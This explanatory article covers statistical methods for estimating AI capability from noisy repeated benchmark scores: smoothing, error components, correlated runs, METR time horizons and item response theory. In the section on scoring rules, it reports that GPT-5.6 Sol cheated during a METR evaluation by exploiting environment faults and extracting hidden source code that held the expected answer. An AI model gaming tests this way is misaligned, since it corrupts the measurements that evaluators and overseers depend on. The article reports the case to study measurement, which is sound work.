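# Estimating AI capabilities from noisy repeated evaluations with temporal smoothing

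## What repeated evaluations measure, and what smoothing adds

Temporal smoothing is a family of statistical methods that estimate a changing quantity from a series of imperfect measurements. In AI evaluation, the quantity is capability, meaning how well a system can perform a class of tasks, and the measurements are its scores on repeated tests. Each estimate uses scores from earlier and later dates as well as its own. Much of the mathematics comes from engineering, where R. E. Kalman introduced the Kalman filter in 1960, which engineers still use to track moving objects. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, use closely related models for pupils who take many tests over several years.

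Suppose an evaluator tests an AI system once a quarter and records scores of 0.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 1.4. These are logits, a way of writing success rates, and they correspond to 50%, 71%, 62% and 80% of tasks solved. The score fell in the third quarter. Whether to conclude that capability fell too depends on how much a score can differ from the system's actual capability, and on how much capability is likely to change in three months.

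The logit of a success rate p is the logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A success rate of 50% means even odds, and its logit is 0. At 80% the odds are four to one and the logit is about 1.39; at 20% they are one to four and the logit is about −1.39. Percentages are limited to between 0 and 100, so a system at 98% cannot gain another five points however much it improves, but logits have no upper or lower limit. Equal steps in logits multiply the odds by equal factors, so the step from 50% to 80% is the same size as the step from 80% to about 94%. A model of growth on this scale can let capability rise indefinitely without ever predicting a success rate above 100%. However, a score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite logit.

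### Capability and the scores that stand in for it

An evaluator never observes capability. The evaluator observes answers to a finite set of questions, with one wording and one set of settings, and infers from them how the system would do more generally. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that people treat benchmark results as direct measurements when they are really inferences, and that every such inference presupposes a theory of capability, usually one that nobody has stated. Behind an ordinary percentage score they find classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century and which psychologists developed for human test-takers. It writes a score as

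y = θ + e

where y is the observed score, θ is capability and e is error. The theory assumes that the error averages zero and has no relation to capability. If so, the average over many parallel versions of a test converges on θ. Item response theory, which estimates test-takers' abilities and test items' difficulties together, defines θ differently but also treats it as something to infer.

Jo and Wilson doubt that AI systems meet these assumptions. A system's answers can shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the surrounding context or the settings that control how it samples its output. An evaluator who keeps the same set-up reproduces the same shift, so the average of a hundred such scores converges on capability plus the shift. Smoothing doesn't remove the shift either, because it is also a form of averaging.

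The variance of the part of the error that changes from test to test is the average of its squared distances from its mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models by reinforcement learning, gives a 95% band of roughly ±16 percentage points for a score near 50% on 36 questions. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.33 logits.

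If each of the four quarterly scores came from a fresh draw of 36 questions, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 logits. The fall from 0.9 to 0.5 is smaller than that, so it would be weak evidence of a change in capability. With 500 fresh questions a quarter, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 0.14, and the draw of questions would be unlikely to explain the same fall. Interpreting the fall therefore requires the measurement variance, r, as well as the scores.

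Correlation describes whether two quantities tend to be high together and low together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Errors become correlated when tests have something in common. For example, if an evaluator reuses one unusually hard set of questions every quarter, the scores will all be too low. Averaging the scores does not reduce this shared error, but subtracting one score from another removes most of it, so a comparison between quarters can be more trustworthy than either score.

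### Filtering, smoothing and forecasting

Filtering, smoothing and forecasting are three ways to estimate capability from the quarterly series. Filtering estimates capability in the third quarter from the scores of the first three quarters. Smoothing also uses the fourth quarter's score to estimate capability in the third. Forecasting uses all four scores to estimate capability in a fifth quarter, which has no score yet.

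Filtering usually comes first in the computation as well. In the standard method, which *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* (2024) describes, a forward pass through the data produces the filtered estimates, and a backward pass then refines each one using later observations.

Whether an evaluator needs an estimate from the results so far or from the whole record depends on the decision. Wang, Berger and Burdick (2013) needed both in *Bayesian Analysis of Dynamic Item Response Models in Educational Testing*. Their data came from 1,983 pupils in a Mississippi school district who took computer-generated reading tests at irregular intervals between 2007 and 2009. To match a pupil with a suitable article, the program needed an estimate from the tests taken so far. To study how reading ability had grown, the researchers could use the whole record. A company deciding whether to release a model is limited to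 the results so far, like the reading program, because next quarter's score may show that this quarter's was a fluke but will come too late for the decision.

Scores from neighbouring quarters also carry information about capability in a given quarter. The fourth score, 1.4, equals third-quarter capability plus the gain between the third and fourth quarters plus the error of the fourth test. It is therefore also a measurement of third-quarter capability, but a less precise one than the third score, because it includes the gain as well as its own test error. The second score is informative for the same reason, since it differs from third-quarter capability only by the gain between the second and third quarters and its own test error. An analyst who knows the typical gain per quarter can correct for it, which leaves only the unpredictable part of the change as extra noise. The variance of that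 part is the process variance, q. When q is small compared with r, neighbouring scores are nearly as informative as the score from the date itself. When q is much larger than r, they are almost useless, and the best estimate for a date stays close to the score from that date.

In the example, the third score is lower than both of its neighbours, so smoothing would raise the third-quarter estimate above 0.5, by an amount that depends on q and r. The apparent fall would shrink and might disappear.

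This reasoning depends on three assumptions. Capability must change in a way that the analyst's growth model can describe, such as slow drift or steady improvement. The errors at different dates must be independent, or the analyst must know how they are related. The scores must also be on the same scale, so that 0.9 stands for the same capability in every quarter.

Suppose instead that the developer shipped a faulty update in the third quarter and withdrew it in the fourth, so capability really did fall. A smoother designed for gradual change would still pull the estimate back up, and would give it a narrower error band than the raw score had. *Performance of the Kalman Filter and Smoother for Benchmark Studies* (2025), an engineering paper, analyses a similar mismatch in tests of tracking algorithms, where the tests use one fixed path but the algorithms assume that the path comes from a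 random process. Under the assumed model, the estimates are unbiased only on average over all the paths the model could generate. They can be biased for any single path, including the one history an AI system has.

Some researchers use less information from neighbouring dates, or none. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, estimates one capability number per model from many benchmarks, then pulls the least precise estimates towards the average of the models first priced in the same month. This uses timing without assuming anything about how capabilities change from one month to the next. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, also without assumptions about how capabilities evolve over time, and uses the result to look for sudden accelerations. Leaving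 out such assumptions makes sense for that purpose, since a growth model that assumes steady progress would flatten part of any jump.

The simplest smoother is a moving average, such as the mean of the last three scores. It reduces independent errors but lags behind a rising trend. If capability rises by 0.4 logits a quarter, the mean of the last three quarters equals the capability one quarter ago, which is 0.4 too low. A five-quarter average is 0.8 too low. Centring the window on the quarter of interest removes the lag where the trend is linear, but this requires a later score, which does not exist for the most recent quarter. A smoother with a growth model can avoid the lag by adding the expected gain to older scores before combining them. It can also give precise scores more weight than noisy ones, whereas a plain moving average weights them equally.

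### What evaluators repeat

"Repeated evaluation" can mean retesting one deployed system, testing successive checkpoints of one training run, or testing successive models in order of release. The arithmetic of smoothing is the same in all three cases, but the reasons for expecting continuity differ.

A deployed system may not change between tests, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed until the developer replaces them. While the weights are fixed, most of the variation in its scores is error. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, most of them daily, on a benchmark of about a hundred pass-or-fail questions from 17 to 31 August 2026. No model showed a consistent trend up or down, but scores fluctuated enough to change the rankings. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored above GPT-5.5 on 17 August and below it on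 23 and 26 August. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues interpret the fluctuations as a sign that models may both improve and degrade after release. Chance explains that swap at least as well, since the two models averaged 73% and 72% over the period and a single answer is worth about one point.

Deployed systems do sometimes change, however. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) warns that the model underneath an application can change while the application's code stays the same, and recommends logging the exact model version at every run. The changes can be large. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June 2023, a drop of about 1.6 logits. The natural growth model for a deployed system is therefore a flat line with occasional jumps. Smoothing is safe along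 a flat stretch but blurs any jump it crosses, so a version log helps the analyst decide where to break the series. A flat series is also weaker evidence of stability than it seems unless its noise is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore reports, whenever it finds no drift, how large a drift it could have missed.

Checkpoints are copies of a model that its developers save at intervals during training. Each one is produced by applying a limited number of training updates to the one before, so we can expect neighbouring checkpoints to resemble each other. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) uses this expectation in a method for choosing training prompts. The method keeps an estimate, in logits, of the model's success rate on every prompt. At each training step, it widens the uncertainty of every estimate because the model has just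 changed, and updates the estimates for the prompts that the model has just attempted.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. The questions were the same each time, so the variation came from changes in the weights rather than the draw of questions. An analyst can count this variation as either a change in capability or measurement error. Heineman and colleagues treat it as noise, and averaging over checkpoints consistently improved their predictions of how larger models would perform.

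Choosing the highest point in such a series is riskier than averaging the series. *What Broke & Why* describes a project whose developers had been picking checkpoints by their scores on 36 questions. When they tested again on 500 samples, the peaks shrank by 7 to 11 points, and the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints were smaller than the noise. Their choice of the best version in the family was the only one that held up.

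The best-known series of measurements across successive models uses the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. The evaluation organisation METR runs each system six times on every task, fits a curve of success against task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

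Consecutive models in this series can differ in almost every respect, including developer, size, training data and the software through which they act. A new release from another company is not built on the previous model's weights. The general level of the field may still change smoothly, because developers share methods, buy similar hardware and compete for the same customers. Smoothing over release dates therefore assumes that a model's release date is informative about its capability. A small, cheap model released in the same month as a flagship is a clear exception. The choice of models also matters, because METR measures only some releases and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones.

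There is a strong incentive to smooth METR's time horizons because the individual measurements are imprecise. A METR note on the limits of the measure gives the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, since the models' performance is correlated. The note treats the long-run slope as more reliable than any single model's value, which is reasonable when the horizons in the series span several orders of magnitude.

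All of this requires a fixed scale, which is hard to maintain when models become too capable for their tests. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, it added 73, removed 15 and revised the definition or the human time estimate of 53 others. METR's further update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If one model is tested before such a revision and another after it, part of any jump between them may come from the change in the test.

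Even with a fixed set of tasks, equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily with the logarithm of task length. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A smoother that works on the logarithm of the time horizon treats the two steps as equal, so its estimates could show a burst of progress when the horizon is only passing through the easier range.

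## Listing the sources of error and finding which are shared

A smoother needs a value for r, the measurement variance. The spread of scores across repeated runs of the same test captures only part of r, because an unchanged set-up can shift all the scores together. An analyst who set r from that spread alone would give each score too much weight.

An error inventory guards against this. The evaluator goes through the steps between the system and its published score. At each step, the evaluator writes down what could reasonably have been different, which results would have changed together, and what someone would have to repeat to average the difference out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, puts the same idea into a formula. Without its interaction terms, and with a term added for sessions, it is

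Var(score) = σ²_task/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_grader/M + σ²_session/S + σ²_run/(total runs)

where N, V, M and S are the numbers of tasks, prompts, graders and sessions. A session here means a batch of runs made together on the same machines, with the same limits and the same version of the interface. Each error shrinks only with the number of independent draws of it, so a thousand runs in one session still leave the session term at full size.

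| Source of error | More runs? | More tasks? | More sessions? | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation between runs | Yes | Yes, since they add runs | Yes, since they add runs | |
| Sample of tasks | No | Yes | No | |
| Task families | No | Only from new families | No | |
| Session: hardware limits, time-outs, interface version | No | No | Yes, if conditions vary | Fix and record the conditions |
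| Prompts and agent software | No | No | No | Vary them, or name the one used |
| Grader | Random slips only | Random slips only | Random slips only | More graders, checks against known answers |
| Scoring rule | No | No | No | Fix it in advance, report alternatives |

### Random variation between runs

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Small differences can grow when a model works as an agent, using software tools to complete a task in many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature, running each ten times on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first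 few percent of their text and then followed different solution strategies. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the variation, because the hardware and software that run the model add small numerical differences.

More runs reduce this error, though slowly. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. A standard deviation of 1.5 points per run gives the same figures. With 9 runs each, the difference between two agents' averages has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(2/9), or about 0.7 points. A true gap of 2 points is 2.8 times that, the usual requirement for an 80% chance of detection.

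### What correlated runs are worth

That calculation treats the runs as independent. Suppose instead that each of n runs has error variance σ² and that the errors of any two runs have correlation ρ, so that their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the sum of the errors contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

Var(sum) = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

The mean is the sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n²:

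Var(mean) = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The variance of the mean is σ²/n when ρ = 0 and σ² when ρ = 1, in which case extra runs don't reduce it. For eight runs with ρ = 0.5, the bracketed term, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, equals 4.5 and the variance is 0.56σ², compared with 0.125σ² for eight independent runs. The effective number of runs is n divided by the bracketed term, which is 8/4.5, or about 1.8.

If each run's error is the sum of a part shared by all runs and a part of its own, ρ is the fraction of the error variance that comes from the shared part. As the number of runs n grows, the effective number of runs approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of runs is equivalent to only two independent ones.

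### The sample of tasks

Two runs on the same task share its difficulty. This is a source of error if the score is meant to estimate how the system would do on similar tasks in general, because the luck of drawing an easy or hard task affects every run on it. An evaluator who cares only about those particular tasks wants the score to reflect their difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that rerunning a fixed set of tasks can't measure this error directly.

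In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly repeated runs on the same problem are correlated, using single-answer programming problems. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. About 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs. When the problems are treated as a sample from a wider population, two runs on the same problem had a median correlation of 0.74. Five runs on a problem were therefore worth about 1.3 independent runs, and more runs would have added little. For the median model, even unlimited runs would narrow the error band by only 14% compared with a single run.

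In the same data, pooling all 495 runs of a model as if they were independent gives an error band about half as wide as it should be for generalising to new problems. For the 99 problems themselves, the band is about twice as wide as it should be, because it counts the lasting differences between problems as random variation. With correctly computed bands, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per problem, which is enough to estimate the components, and using the rest of the budget for new problems.

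That advice may not apply to agents, which can be much less consistent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 configurations of an agent on each of four scientific tasks. Differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts. The correlation between runs also depends on the benchmark. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains that this correlation reflects both how much the tasks differ in difficulty and how consistent the agent is. Evaluators should therefore estimate ρ for the system and tasks they are testing.

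### Dependence between runs in METR's data

METR also estimates time horizons from repeated runs, usually six or eight on each task. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the runs behave as if they were independent, given the fitted curve of success against task length. A version of METR's model with independent runs predicts that an AI's runs on a task will all succeed or all fail for about 60% of AI-task pairs, but in the data this happens for 83% of them.

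The 60% figure depends on the fitted curve being correct, and the curve assigns the same chance of success to all tasks of the same length. But tasks of the same length can differ a great deal in difficulty. According to METR, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of the excess agreement therefore comes from differences in difficulty that task length does not capture. Some may also come from a system being unusually good or bad at a particular task compared with other systems.

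Nguyen and Fithian's model handles these separately. It estimates a difficulty for every task, then allows for leftover dependence with a beta-binomial distribution. Let m be the success probability that the model predicts for one AI on one task. An ordinary binomial model would use m for every run. The beta-binomial model first draws a probability p for that pair from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1, and then uses the same p for all n runs:

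p ~ Beta(mφ, (1 − m)φ), where φ = (1 − ρ)/ρ

number of successes ~ Binomial(n, p)

The average of p is m, and its variance is ρm(1 − m). The number of successes in n runs then has variance nm(1 − m)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. The bracketed factor is the same as in the formula for correlated runs. With m = 0.5 and eight runs, the chance that all the runs agree is 0.8% if they are independent and about 39% if ρ = 0.5. An AI-task pair with many runs therefore gets less weight under this model than it would if its runs were independent, because its later runs largely repeat what the earlier ones showed.

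METR tried a simpler beta-binomial model in a March 2026 note on its modelling choices. It fixed the variance of p at a tenth of m(1 − m), which corresponds to ρ = 0.1, so eight runs carry as much information as 4.7 independent runs. At ρ = 0.5, they would carry less than half as much.

### Task families and the hierarchical bootstrap

Tasks can also be related. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks, with between 1 and 20 in each. A system that solves one task in a family is more likely to solve the others, so a twentieth similar task adds less information than a task of a new kind. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

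To calculate error bands, METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap imitates the collection of new data by drawing at random from the data already collected, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all. METR's version works in levels:

1. Draw families at random from the list of families.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks.
3. Within each drawn task, draw attempts.
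4. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve again and record the time horizon.

The spread of the recorded horizons over many repetitions gives the error band. Each family enters or leaves the simulated data as a whole, so the band accounts for the similarity between its members without the analyst having to specify a correlation. A bootstrap that drew individual attempts from one large pool would break up the families and make the band too narrow.

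For recent models, the resulting bands often range from half to twice the estimate, and METR considers task selection the main source of uncertainty. A few tasks can change the estimate substantially. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes the drop to the model's high scores on RE-Bench, a group of five research-engineering tasks.

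A bootstrap can only capture error from a source that the data sample more than once. If METR ran a system in a single session with one scoring rule, the bootstrap's uncertainty band could not include the error from the choice of session or scoring rule, and the evaluator would have to measure those errors separately.

### Sessions and infrastructure

The best published measurements of infrastructure effects come from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Anthropic's engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents, under six limits on computing resources, keeping the tasks and agent software the same. Under the tightest limits, the system stopped a run as soon as it exceeded the memory or processing power that the benchmark recommends for the task. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than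 with the tightest ones.

Raising the resource limits to about three times the recommended level cut the share of runs that failed because of the infrastructure from 5.8% to 2.1%. The success rate hardly moved, since most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The extra resources made the tasks easier, because the agent could now install large software packages or run tests that needed a lot of memory. Memory mattered less on SWE-bench, where providing five times the baseline raised the score by 1.54 points.

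A resource limit that stays the same in every session shifts all the scores equally, so running more sessions will not reveal it. If the limit changes between quarters, it can look like a change in capability. Conditions that fluctuate, such as the load on a provider's servers, produce a true session effect, which averages out over more sessions. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because responses slow down when traffic is heavy, but did not quantify the effect. It recommends running public coding evaluations at several times on several days. Zhou and colleagues could not have reliably detected such an effect because they submitted all five runs of a problem in the same batch.

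Infrastructure trouble can also change the set of tasks. Epoch AI notes that infrastructure difficulties led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. A system that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would have solved.

### Prompts and agent software

Wiedmann and colleagues varied how much they told their agent about each task, from the task description alone to a full recipe. This affected the results more than the time limit or replacing the underlying model with one roughly eleven times its size. Evaluators who change their instructions between quarters could therefore cause a larger jump in scores than a new model would.

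Averaging over prompts is sensible only when the prompts are interchangeable. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, propose deciding this before the analysis. The evaluator should average over several values of a setting, such as the exact wording of the instructions, if the published result doesn't mention the setting and any value could replace any other. If the result does name the setting, such as the number of solved examples in the prompt, each value needs its own result. In their example, which uses a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no solved examples and trailed it by 16.6 points with two. Averaging puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Repeated evaluations therefore need a separate series for each value of such a setting.

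### Graders and scoring rules

Many evaluations use a second language model to grade the answers. Messing examined a safety benchmark in which three such graders judged 141 responses. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. He projected that using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three graders and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as using one of each, and would reduce the error by only about another 5%.

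*CyclicJudge* (2026) also found that differences in strictness dominated the error on two benchmarks of open-ended conversation. On a multiple-choice test, which needs no grader, Messing found that the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Because the main source of error differs so much between evaluations, he recommends a small pilot study before spending the main budget.

Adding graders brings the result closer to the average grader's opinion, which may be wrong. Automated tests can be faulty too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. More runs or sessions would not fix those tasks, and new tasks from the same process might have the same faults, so someone has to check the tasks and the marking by hand.

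The scoring rule determines how marks become a result, including what happens to doubtful runs. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The 50% time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

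| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. The interval for the standard rule excludes both of the other estimates because it is calculated with the scoring held fixed. More runs would narrow the intervals but would not bring the estimates closer together. Leaving the attempts out also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

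The evaluator should apply one rule at every date in a series and rescore the older runs if the rule changes. When the choice of rule matters this much, smoothing a separate series under each plausible rule is better than averaging the results, because an average of 11 and 270 hours would not estimate the result under either rule.

### An experiment that separates the components

The session effect is the hardest component to find in existing data, because most evaluations of a system take place in a single session. To measure it, an evaluator can run the same version of the system on the same tasks in several sessions, held on different days and at different times of day. If the version changes between sessions, the effect of the update will look like a session effect. In each session, the evaluator runs every task several times in random order, logs the hardware limits, time-outs and interface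 version, and saves complete transcripts.

Call one run through the whole set of tasks a pass. The score of pass j in session s is

x_sj = μ + b_s + e_sj

where μ is the system's average score on these tasks, b_s is the session effect and e_sj is the variation between passes. The spread of the scores within sessions gives an estimate of σ²_run, here the variance of a whole pass. The spread of the session averages contains the session effect plus what remains of the run-to-run variation after averaging R passes, so

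σ²_session = (variance of session averages) − σ²_run / R

Suppose an evaluator runs six sessions of four passes each. Scores within a session have a variance of 1.44, in squared percentage points, and the six session averages have a variance of 1.36. Variation within sessions contributes 1.44/4 = 0.36 to the variance of the averages, so the variance between sessions is 1.36 − 0.36 = 1.00, a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Two passes in the same session therefore have a correlation of 1.00/2.44, or 0.41, and averaging four of them is about as precise as averaging 1.8 independent passes.

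The result also shows how best to divide 24 passes among sessions. If all 24 are run in one session, their average has a standard deviation of 1.03 points. Six sessions of four passes reduce this to 0.48, and 24 sessions of one pass reduce it to 0.32. The last design is best for measuring the system, but it can't separate the components, because that takes at least two passes in some of the sessions.

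Six sessions give only a rough estimate of a variance. In this example, the 95% range for the standard deviation of the session effect runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.8 points. With the same budget, twelve sessions of two would typically lower the upper end to about 2.1. If the session effect is small, the subtraction can give a negative number by chance. When it does, the evaluator should set the estimate to zero and report the upper end of the range.

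The evaluator can use the same data to study other sources of error with little extra work. Comparing sessions task by task would show whether the bad ones affected mainly long tasks, which would suggest time-outs. The evaluator can also regrade the saved transcripts with another grader or scoring rule, and use the hierarchical bootstrap to estimate the error from the choice of tasks and families. Only the effects of prompts and agent software require more runs to measure, and a subset of the tasks may be enough.

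In this example, a quarterly evaluation with one session of four passes would have a measurement variance r of 1.00 + 0.36 = 1.36 for performance on these tasks. An analyst who looked only at agreement within the session would set r to 0.36 and treat each score as nearly four times as informative as it is.

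## Turning scores into measurements of capability

A measurement model needs a value for r and an equation that links scores to capability. The shape of that equation makes r change as a system improves.

Take a single test of n tasks. Suppose that the tasks are equally hard and that success on one has no bearing on success on another. The number of successes, k, then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin:

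k ~ Binomial(n, p), where logit(p) = θ − d

Here p is the system's true success rate and d is the difficulty of the test. With only one test, the analyst can set d to 0, so capability equals logit(p). The logit of the observed success rate, y = logit(k/n), is then an estimate of capability.

The observed rate k/n has variance p(1 − p)/n. A small change in the rate changes the logit by 1/[p(1 − p)] times as much, and the variance grows by the square of that factor:

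Var(y) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n] × 1/[p(1 − p)]² = 1/[np(1 − p)]

For a test of 100 tasks, this gives:

| True success rate | Logit | Standard deviation of the score | Variance of the logit | Standard deviation of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5.0 points | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.0 points | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 1.4 points | 0.51 | 0.71 |

As a system approaches 100%, its percentage score varies less, but the estimate of its capability becomes less certain. On a 100-task test, two extra correct answers raise the logit by 0.08 if they take the score from 49% to 51%, and by 1.12 if they take it from 97% to 99%. At 98%, an evaluator would need nearly 1,300 tasks to match the precision of 100 tasks at 50%. The same happens as a score approaches 0%.

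The other errors in the inventory also need to be converted to logits. A session effect of 1 percentage point is 0.04 logits at a score of 50% and about 0.5 logits at 98%. Repeated runs of the same tasks add less information than the formula implies, because their results are correlated.

### Saturated tests

Researchers call a test saturated when several systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The most precise average of independent measurements weights each one by the inverse of its variance. If a system scores 50% on a hard test and 98% on an easy one, each with 100 tasks, this rule gives the easy test 93% of the weight.

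A smoother applies the same principle when it compares a new score with its prediction. The gain, K, is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of that variance and r. If the prediction has a variance of 0.10, the gain is 0.71 for a score near 50% and 0.16 for a score near 98%. An analyst who used an r of 0.04 for both scores would move the estimate more than four times as far as they should in response to the saturated test, and could mistake two lucky answers for rapid progress.

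The logit of a perfect score is infinite, even though a system with a true success rate of 98% has a 13% chance of solving all 100 tasks. One common fix adds half a success and half a failure to the counts, which gives a logit of 5.3, but that value depends mostly on the amount added. It is better to model the counts directly with a binomial distribution. A perfect score is then evidence that θ is above about 3.5, but it sets no upper limit. A system below 3.5 would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time.

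Using the counts also prevents a bias. Suppose a system scores 97 and then 99 on two sets of 100 tasks. If the analyst calculates each variance from the observed score, the 97 gets about three times the weight of the 99, and the weighted average of the logits is 3.76. Pooling the counts gives 196 out of 200, a logit of 3.89.

These formulas assume that scores can range from 0% to 100%. But guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and faulty tasks can put the highest attainable score well below 100%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes a rescaling that sets the guessing score to 0 and the highest attainable score to 1. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers, so the highest attainable score was 57%. Rescaling changes a raw score of 40% to 70% and raises its logit from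 −0.41 to 0.86. Without rescaling, progress would appear to stall as systems approached 57%.

### Item response theory

The binomial-logit model gives a whole test one difficulty. Item response theory can give every task its own:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

The system succeeds half the time when its ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, d. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply the success rate changes around that point. A system one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a = 1 and 95% of the time if a = 3.

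Rearranging the formula gives θ = d + logit(p)/a. If the analyst knows a and d, an estimate of θ from n similar tasks has variance 1/[na²p(1 − p)]. Doubling the discrimination reduces this variance as much as quadrupling the number of tasks, if the success rate stays the same. But a test with high discrimination saturates sooner, because a smaller gain in capability raises the success rate from 20% to 80%.

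In practice the analyst has to estimate abilities, difficulties and discriminations together, by finding the values that best fit all the results. The results do not determine the zero or the unit of the scale, so the analyst has to set both by convention. As Ho and colleagues explain, adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling all of them while halving every discrimination.

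The method is appealing because it can compare two systems that were tested on different tasks. The documentation for Stata, a statistics package, calls this property invariance, meaning that estimates of ability should agree, apart from sampling error, whichever items they come from. This definition requires the model to fit the population exactly, which rarely happens with real data.

### Linking benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

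Suppose system A has taken only test X, system C has taken only test Y, and system B has taken both. Each test has 100 tasks and a discrimination of 1. On X, A scores 50% and B scores 80%, so B is 1.39 logits more capable than A. On Y, B scores 30% and C scores 60%, so C is 1.25 logits more capable than B. C is therefore 2.64 logits more capable than A, although they have no test in common. From B's two scores, Y is 2.23 logits harder than X, so we would expect A to score about 10% on Y.

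The link between X and Y depends entirely on B's results, and sampling error in B's two scores gives the estimated difference in difficulty a standard deviation of 0.33 logits. Any error in that estimate shifts every system that took only Y relative to every system that took only X, and testing more systems on Y alone won't reduce it. If ten systems took both tests and their errors were independent, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.10.

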